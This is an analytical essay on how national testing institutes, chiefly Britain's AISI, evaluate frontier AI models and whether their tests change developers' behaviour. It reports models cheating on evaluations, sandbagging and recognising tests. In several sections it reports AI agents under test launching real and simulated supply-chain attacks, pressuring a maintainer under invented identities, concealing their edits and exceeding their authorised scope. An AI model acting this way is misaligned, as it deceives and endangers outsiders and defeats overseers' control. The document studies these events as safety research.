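# Can countries without frontier AI labs shape frontier AI safety by testing models?

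## What evaluation capacity is and how influence can be recognised

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are mostly in the United States or China. People worldwide use the models, but governments outside those two countries have little say over how the companies build them. Since 2023, some of those governments have set up institutes to test frontier models, written testing software, or worked on technical standards for testing. It is less clear how often this work changes what the companies do.

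### Middle powers

A frontier model's risks reach countries that had no part in making it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every product built on it inherits them. The dangers it describes include help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, skill at attacking computer systems, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Its clearest example is sexual imagery of children. The developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce such imagery, but a user may produce it wherever the model is available.

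Schwab and colleagues define a middle power as a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. This definition puts Kenya and Nigeria in the same group as Germany, Japan and the European Union, whereas international relations scholars tend to define middle powers by wealth, military strength or diplomatic conduct. People disagree about what middle powers should attempt. The policy writer Anton Leicht, for example, thinks they should leave frontier development alone and govern how AI is used.

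For this definition, Schwab and colleagues take the threshold for a frontier developer from a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, which sets it at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. A country leaves the group once a company headquartered there has trained a model on that scale. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates suggest that neither had reached the threshold by 30 July 2026.

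*Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Mistral has since released a larger model, trained for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. A chip of that generation can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used in training. If the 4,000 chips ran for sixty days at 40 per cent of that speed, they performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the Californian figure. Mistral describes the model as competitive with the strongest open models. France therefore has a serious developer of its own, and Mistral planned to include government authorities in about three weeks of testing before publishing the model's parameters.

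Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its head office in London. A strict reading of the headquarters test would exclude Britain from the group, but Schwab and colleagues include it. The best reason to do so is that DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an American company, and no British law requires developers to submit models for testing. Still, Britain has a pool of people who have worked at a frontier developer, which Kenya and Chile lack, so Britain's results are weak evidence of what those countries could achieve.

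### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model to measure something about it. Evaluation capacity is the staff, computing power, test methods, software and model access that a body needs to run evaluations independently. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has a good deal of each. It says it has over 100 technical staff and "priority access" to top models.

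Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model could help an inexperienced criminal break into a company's network. The testers begin by setting out how the model could contribute to the break-in, because a score on a coding exercise means little until someone has explained which step of an attack it represents. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's account of its first year, recommends that the prompts then imitate the person in question, which here means asking what a novice would ask. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from INESIA, France's evaluation institute, that testers short of time and money should first settle what decision their work will inform and what result would change it.

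Testers also need tasks to give the model. AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers hide an item in a target computer system and the model has to find it, so a program can mark each attempt. Many testers will take tasks from public collections instead. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network, or NAAIMES), which joins testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns about tasks so easy that all strong models score alike, and about tasks that may have been in the model's training data.

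The institute then needs the model, which only the developer can supply before release. AISI asks for both the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers who have only the public version can easily mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it.

Even a cooperative model may do badly if its instructions are poor or it lacks the right tools. Testers therefore spend much of their time on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can really do. They reword prompts, give the model software tools, let it reason for longer, train it further on similar problems, or break its safeguards. Elicitation can also inflate the result if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests that out of 100 tasks, testers use two to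 five for free experiment and 70 to 80 for tuning, and leave 20 to 30 untouched until the end.

Scoring a captured flag is simple. For written answers, testers often have a second AI model grade them against an expert's marking guide, then compare a sample of its grades with human ones. Testers also need to read the logs, since a model can score well by finding a solution file that somebody left in the test environment. Small test sets also give imprecise scores. If a model solves 10 of 25 held-back tasks, it scores 40 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 20 to 60 per cent, which is too wide to distinguish the model from one that solves half the tasks.

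The last step is to report the results. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to understand and trust the result. Evaluators have to leave out some details, such as working methods for getting round a safeguard. AISI estimated that a light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that a deep round with outside experts takes several weeks. To save time, it wrote its methods and draft reports before the model arrived. It also thought the science was too new for any such test to certify a model as safe.

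### Kinds of test and kinds of access

The break-in example is a capability test, which measures what a model can do. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past the protections the developer has added. For instance, AISI's testers have timed how long they need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the protections were improving, but every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

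A behaviour test, which specialists call a propensity evaluation, measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In September 2026 AISI published one on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks compromise software that other people rely on. A particular weakness of behaviour tests is that some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international expert review. The Network adds that a model may have noticed the test even if it never mentions it.

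The type of test affects what a developer can do about the result. A safeguard test yields a specific attack, which the developer can often block without changing the rest of the model. A dangerous capability or unwanted behaviour may require retraining or withholding the model, both of which cost much more. Most of outside testers' visible successes are therefore likely to involve safeguards.

Access varies even more than the tests do. With public access, an institute uses the model as any customer does, after release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the drawbacks: safeguards may hide what the model can do, usage limits may prevent enough repeat runs, and any harm may already have begun. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, remove some of these limits, but they are less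 capable than frontier models. AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A country without an agreement with any developer can therefore still learn a fair amount about what frontier models could do half a year ago.

Early access means testing a model before release, with different levels of access to it. Most evaluators can only send the model inputs and read the outputs, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal calculations and some ability to train it further. White-box access gives testers full access to those calculations. Deeper access helps testers find hidden abilities but raises the risk of leaking trade secrets. Time often limits testers more than depth of access does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose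 AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

Access to a developer's internal records lets an outsider check the company's reasoning as well as its model. METR, an American non-profit evaluator, had some of this access when it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to source code, training data and internal test results as "highly limited", and access of any kind as dependent in practice on the developer's discretion. Governments can hire staff and buy computing power, but most have to ask developers for access to their internal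 records.

### Influence and the routes to it

An evaluator has influence when a developer changes its model, safeguards, release decision, safety policy or test methods in a way that it would not have done without the evaluator. An institute's briefing may help a minister understand the next generation of models, an official may comment on a company's draft safety policy, or a company may thank an institute in a launch announcement. These can be useful, but they can all happen without changing a model, and they don't count as influence under this definition. AISI aims both to equip governments with an understanding of the risks and to "affect how AI is developed", and it could succeed at the first while failing at the second.

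A test could lead to a change at the developer by several routes:

- A private report. In September 2025 AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* described work with Anthropic and OpenAI, alongside the US government's testing centre, CAISI, to find and repair weaknesses. Both companies gave AISI tools and safeguard details that they do not publish.
- Publication, which puts pressure on the developer through its customers, investors and legislators.
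- A shared method, such as a guide or a free piece of testing software that the developer adopts for its own tests.
- A technical standard, especially one that a law or a large customer recognises.
- A legal order. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, can require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.
- Evidence that a weaker government hands to a stronger one. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country could keep its own database of serious incidents and share it with the AI Office.

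Almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues examined outside the EU can issue orders that developers must legally obey. Developers are free to ignore a private report or a guide.

Causation is hard to establish for any of these routes. If an institute reports a jailbreak in May and the developer's June release blocks it, the report may not be the reason. The developer's own testers may have found the weakness in April, other outsiders may have reported it, or the model may have changed during the test for unrelated reasons. Confidentiality usually hides the records that would show what prompted the fix, and the parties who can see them have an interest in presenting the testing as a success. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* credits AISI's findings with strengthening safeguards, which may well be right, but it is a government's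 account of its own institute. Companies that volunteer their models for testing were also probably inclined to fix problems anyway, which makes the effect of testing harder to isolate.

Influence can also be underestimated. A developer that expects an outside test may fix a weakness beforehand, so the testers find nothing and nobody records a change. AISI considers outside evaluation a critical part of companies' incentive to make their best efforts on safety, and such an incentive would leave little evidence.

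The most convincing evidence of influence would combine a dated finding, a specific repair, a second test confirming the repair, and a statement from the developer that it had not known of the problem. A delayed or cancelled release would also be strong evidence if the company gave the outside result as its reason. METR (2026) offers a partial example. It published its original review of Anthropic's risk report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and stated that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the update. Readers can compare the versions, although revising the argument in a report is a smaller change than revising a model.

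Four questions make the cases comparable. Who granted access, and could they have refused? What did the testers find that the developer did not already know? Who had the power to act on the finding? What did the developer then change?

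## Britain's AI Security Institute and what its tests changed

Britain should offer evidence of whether a government can influence frontier developers without legal power over them. AISI has tested frontier models for three years, often before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models with some of the usual safeguards turned off. It cannot order either company to act on the results.

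### Resources and agreements

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not an independent regulator. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and it began evaluating models that November. By May 2024, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, it had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, near several of the companies whose models it tests. It now has over 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with attracting top technical people to government on lower salaries than private companies offer. AISI also funds research elsewhere through its Alignment Project, which has several outside partners. By February 2026, the project had £27 million and was funding 60 projects.

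In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. Some of these were already public when AISI tested them, because the report covers models released from 2022 onwards and AISI did not exist until the end of 2023. AISI had started pre-deployment testing by February 2024. Late that year, it and its American counterpart published two such tests, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

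AISI's position inside the state is part of what it can offer a developer in return. AISI argued in 2024 that state evaluators have unique expertise in judging risks to national security. A company cannot hire an intelligence service to test whether its model would help someone build a weapon, though it can hire biologists and hackers.

The agreements are voluntary. AISI says the British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and that all of them include commitments to work with the institute. Such memoranda state the parties' intentions and normally can't be enforced in court. Google DeepMind has a research partnership with AISI that provides for shared data and joint publications. One of its subjects is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Microsoft reached an agreement in May 2026 that covers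 tests of safeguards and high-risk capabilities.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe the arrangement as dependent on the companies' goodwill. Foreign politics can also interrupt it. In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration asked American developers not to give AISI unreleased models, then reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

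### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its hacking skills. According to the research group Epoch AI, the company launched an initiative worth more than $100 million at the same time to secure critical software. AISI could test a model that ordinary customers could not buy, but only because Anthropic agreed.

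The results are in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The testers began with capture-the-flag exercises at four levels of difficulty, from tasks for a technical non-expert to those for a highly experienced professional. They averaged the results of five runs and let the model use up to 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes) per run on the harder levels. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at the expert tasks. No model had completed any expert task before April 2025.

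Each of these exercises tests one skill, whereas a real break-in takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One of them, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. No earlier model had completed the range. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic.

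With three successes in only ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. The average number of steps is probably a better basis for comparing models, because every attempt counts towards it, including the failures.

Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates the control systems of an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Both ranges are also easier than many real targets. They have no security team and lack common defensive tools, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. It could not say whether the model would get past good defences.

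AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a few weeks later, and it became the second model to finish The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which outperformed GPT-5.5. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, which is better evidence of improvement than the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones, since that rise could be luck.

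Although the two models had fairly similar results, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release while OpenAI launched GPT-5.5. Epoch AI cites sceptics who note that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. AISI's scores evidently did not determine either decision. Anthropic announced its restrictions before AISI published anything, and AISI claimed no part in them. Anthropic may have seen AISI's figures privately beforehand, but that is a guess.

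Publication gave everyone else an independent check. A company's warning that its own product is too dangerous to sell also advertises that product, whereas AISI had no product to promote. AISI advised organisations that might be attacked to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. These effects are useful to defenders, but they are not changes at the developer.

AISI also had to keep replacing its tests. In November 2025, it estimated that AI cyber capability was doubling every eight months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

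AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is described in its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The designers put the network through a security review and did not plant any route in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the model a head start, that the model's cyber safeguards were off, and that the network again had no defenders. Even with those caveats, by the time AISI published the results, it could not use the hardest range it has built to tell good attempts from bad ones, because every attempt had succeeded.

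### Changes at the developers

AISI and its parent department make the broadest claims about what AISI's tests have changed. According to the department's annual report for 2025–26, cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests. The department funds the testing, and its figure doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed.

According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model for certain kinds of malicious request as they did for another released six months earlier. The strongest protections had clearly improved, but AISI found that protections still varied considerably between models. Statements from the developers would help establish whether AISI's reports were the main cause of the improvement.

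AISI's tests have shaped frontier AI safety to some extent. In September 2025, AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies published their own accounts. OpenAI wrote that some of AISI's reports on its protections against biological misuse had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic wrote that an attack found by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than just block that attack. The companies' statements are stronger evidence than AISI's because they link findings to fixes and required the companies to admit that their protections had weaknesses. However, Anthropic credited the American and British testers together, so AISI's share is unclear, and neither company could show how soon its own staff would have found the same weaknesses.

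OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model on 3 September, attributes the company's knowledge of the model's resistance to jailbreaks partly to internal and external "jailbreak testing and remediation". OpenAI also says that it retests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. A weakness that AISI reports could therefore remain in OpenAI's tests for years, changing how the company tests its models as well as leading to a repair. OpenAI's statement credits outside testers as a group, and several organisations besides AISI do this work for the company.

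AISI now has some access to company systems that customers don't see. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems at work. A company has little reason to allow a government to attack those monitors unless it plans to use the results. AISI has also developed an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, and it worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on a study of how attackers could corrupt training data. This work could change how developers test, but AISI's short descriptions of the projects do not cover what the companies did next.

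Outside assessments of AISI are favourable, but they mostly concern its effects on non-profits and governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it highly effective. Apart from the vulnerabilities and the recruitment, they cite the use of its software by safety non-profits and the creation of similar bodies in ten other countries, often with British help.

No one in these accounts, whether AISI, a developer or an outsider, credits AISI with stopping or delaying a release. The changes with the strongest evidence are all fixes to safeguards.

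### Cheating and the July incident

A test result can only influence a developer who believes it. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated, meaning they scored by a route the testers did not intend, in all of its cyber capability evaluations, though not necessarily in most attempts. AISI can therefore no longer treat a captured flag as proof that a model has the skill the exercise was built to measure.

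Models can also find clues in their surroundings that reveal they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, on its own research platform. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.) Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

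Tests can also understate what a model can do. One possible cause is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that some models could sandbag when told to, but had no evidence of any doing so unprompted. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sandbag undetected in tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors. Limits on computing also lower scores. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's cap of 100 million tokens.

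Four days after the cheating report, a routine AISI test went wrong and affected people outside the institute. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers were comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. They gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking. AISI had long considered both choices normal because it wanted to see the most a model could do.

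On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then went through the logs and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

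In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its exercise with a supply-chain attack. It researched the people who maintained the project, then used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept its code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people, including a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it in a secure environment built for the purpose. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

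Going by the figures, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, included an unsanctioned action. That is not a reliable estimate of the model's normal rate, because the runs influenced one another. One agent had left public messages inviting other agents on the same challenge to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. In some runs AISI had also misconfigured the prompt, and the agent wrongly believed that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from real people, but some took unsanctioned actions even when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI could not determine how far the agents understood that the people were real.

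AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second outside tester also disclosed an incident that day, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported incidents in their own testing.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could resume most of its work after making three changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency:

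- Testers now have to justify giving an agent internet access, and finer controls limit what it can reach.
- Monitoring software watches each run as it happens and can flag or block an action that goes out of bounds. In July, general network security had caught the problem after the fact.
- Test designers assume that a capable model may exceed its task, limit the damage it could do beforehand, and check that the task has a legitimate solution.

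### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

During the pause, AISI found a safer way to study the same behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would also attack outsiders when asked only to complete a cyber exercise. It used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole environment, including the websites, the programmers and the results of each command, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. AISI published the results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

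In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 never did, although AISI gave it a smaller set of tests. These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. In a typical run, the model picked an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it and submitted the code under a false identity. In some runs it posted from fake accounts to dispute security reviews that had correctly identified the danger.

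The model often requested permission before acting. The simulation always sent an automatic reply telling the model to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as permission, even after noting that no human had written the reply.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks. In the ten scenarios most likely to set off the behaviour, AISI told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52 per cent) to 4 of 49 (8 per cent). Customers could therefore reduce the problem by wording tasks more clearly, without waiting for OpenAI. But 8 per cent is still high for an attack on strangers that the instructions had ruled out.

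The finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's own. Its system card describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both results could be right, because OpenAI's figure comes from a large sample of everyday work and AISI's from a small set of hacking exercises designed to elicit misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra is also better at hacking, so it may finish attacks that its predecessor would have started and abandoned. AISI tested the model with its cyber classifiers off, which is not how customers would use it. AISI also warned that GPT-6 Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation, which could account for some of the behaviour.

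AISI had therefore found something that OpenAI's headline comparison did not show. OpenAI probably knew about it by the launch. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the release by the analyst firm Futurum Group, lists among the outside test results AISI's finding that the model sometimes went out of scope even when the scope was explicit. OpenAI released the model anyway, with new monitoring for misbehaviour whenever the model uses software tools. This monitoring may not have been a response to AISI, since the company says it is based on a system it had built for internal use. OpenAI traces its stricter internal controls to an earlier incident of its own involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The card's revision log, which runs to 29 September, records no change in response to AISI's report.

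On the day AISI published, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, relaying a report in the Wall Street Journal, said that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These problems closely resemble AISI's finding, but AISI had tested a different model, and the reports attribute the decision to OpenAI's internal tests. AISI's earlier result may have made OpenAI look harder at this kind of behaviour, though no source shows that it did.

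### What the incident did to AISI's authority

Evaluators like AISI ask companies for the least protected versions of their models and promise to keep them contained. In July, AISI failed to do so. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledged that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced. A company that dislikes a future finding can now cite the misconfigured prompts of July, or the setup error in Zero Energy, to question whether AISI ran the test properly.

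The incident also changed the terms of access. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them with new requirements for organisations that run high-risk tests. The requirements may well be sensible, since Anthropic's models had approached real people from a machine outside Anthropic's control. They also mean that the company being tested sets security conditions for its tester, which has no legal power to set conditions of its own.

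OpenAI's behaviour suggests that the damage was limited. Before launching GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it gave AISI the model with the cyber classifiers off, for a test that AISI designed in response to the summer's incidents. OpenAI must therefore have trusted AISI with an unreleased model within about five weeks of the failure, although the test was fully simulated and so required less trust than one with internet access would have.

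AISI also handled the failure well. Its own staff detected the problem, and within a week it published a detailed account that included its own mistakes. The developers had suffered similar failures, so they could hardly claim that their models would have been safe in their own tests. The incident also produced evidence that a better-controlled test might have missed. AISI had never before seen an AI system deceive real people so clearly without specific prompting, and it used the experience to design the GPT-6 Astra test. However, the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

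AISI investigated itself, as developers usually do after their own incidents. In August it said that it intended to have METR do an independent review and that the two were still working out the scope. In October it published a further analysis, also by its own staff, of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. METR would be better placed than AISI to judge whether the new precautions are good enough, and a developer deciding whether to hand over its next unreleased model would have more reason to trust METR's judgment.

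## Who decides whether a foreign institute may test a model

AISI cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. In 2026 it also needed the US government not to object. The government interrupted foreign access to American models twice that year, in June with a legal order to Anthropic and in September with a request to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both interruptions ended within weeks.

### The June order

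On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), AISI, the US government and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

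Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, so its terms also covered AISI's British staff. By several accounts, including Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026), it was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The EU had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos and lost it days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

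The letter cited national security but, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Stanciuc adds that a well-known figure had posted a claimed jailbreak of the model on X two days before the order.

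Anthropic thought the finding far too small to justify withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people. It tested whether eight other models could produce the same attack demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and its own Claude Haiku 4.5. All eight could. Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set down in law. Its evidence on the size of the flaw deserves some caution, because the company was losing business while the order lasted.

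Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the first letter. Reuters saw a second letter, dated 26 June, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 of these partners, all American, including large companies and government agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

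Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government. AISI had the model no later than 25 July, for the cyber tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the usual cyber safeguards were off. AISI went from a legal ban to unusually deep access in about six weeks.

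The order also led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, within 18 days to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The company also promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

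This is clearer evidence of influence than any of AISI's results. There was a specific finding, a repair aimed at it, a second test by CAISI, and a developer that named the cause. But if Anthropic is right, the finding was minor. Anthropic had lost the use of its two best models and needed the government's approval to get them back. That probably mattered more than the severity of the flaw. AISI has reported what look like more serious problems to companies that were free to keep selling.

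A future order could be harder on foreigners. In June, American customers lost access too, and their complaints gave both sides a reason to settle quickly. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey the next order by excluding only foreigners, and would then have less reason to fight it.

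### CAISI and the American first look

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. CAISI had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before 2026, and in May the department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

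CAISI does this work with little money. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its funding for 2026 at about $10 million, and the government money behind AISI at £360 million. The British figure probably covers several years, but the gap is still large. In April, AISI's reputation helped make it the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, but neither its reputation nor its budget protected it in June.

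On 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that asks companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before general release. Chatham House says that an earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days and that lobbying shortened it. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, the order gives the US government an exclusive preview before any other "trusted partner", and a classified threshold determines which models it covers. A foreign institute therefore can't tell in advance whether the US government will get a given model first.

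The preview could leave foreign testers too little time before release, even when nobody means to exclude them. A deep round of AISI's tests takes several weeks. If a company allows 30 days between finishing a model and releasing it, and American agencies use all 30, a foreign institute gets the model at about the same time as the public. The developer could delay the launch, which would cost it money, or let both governments test at once, which would end the American agencies' exclusive access.

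Foreign governments could more easily accept coming second to the United States if they could read the American results. But according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the executive order into effect. The article relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models.

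The Fable 5 case shows this effect. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is describing the government's view of an Anthropic product. If the description is accurate, the Commerce Department's testers did not share the alarm behind the department's order, at least by the end of June. A published CAISI report would have let other governments judge for themselves.

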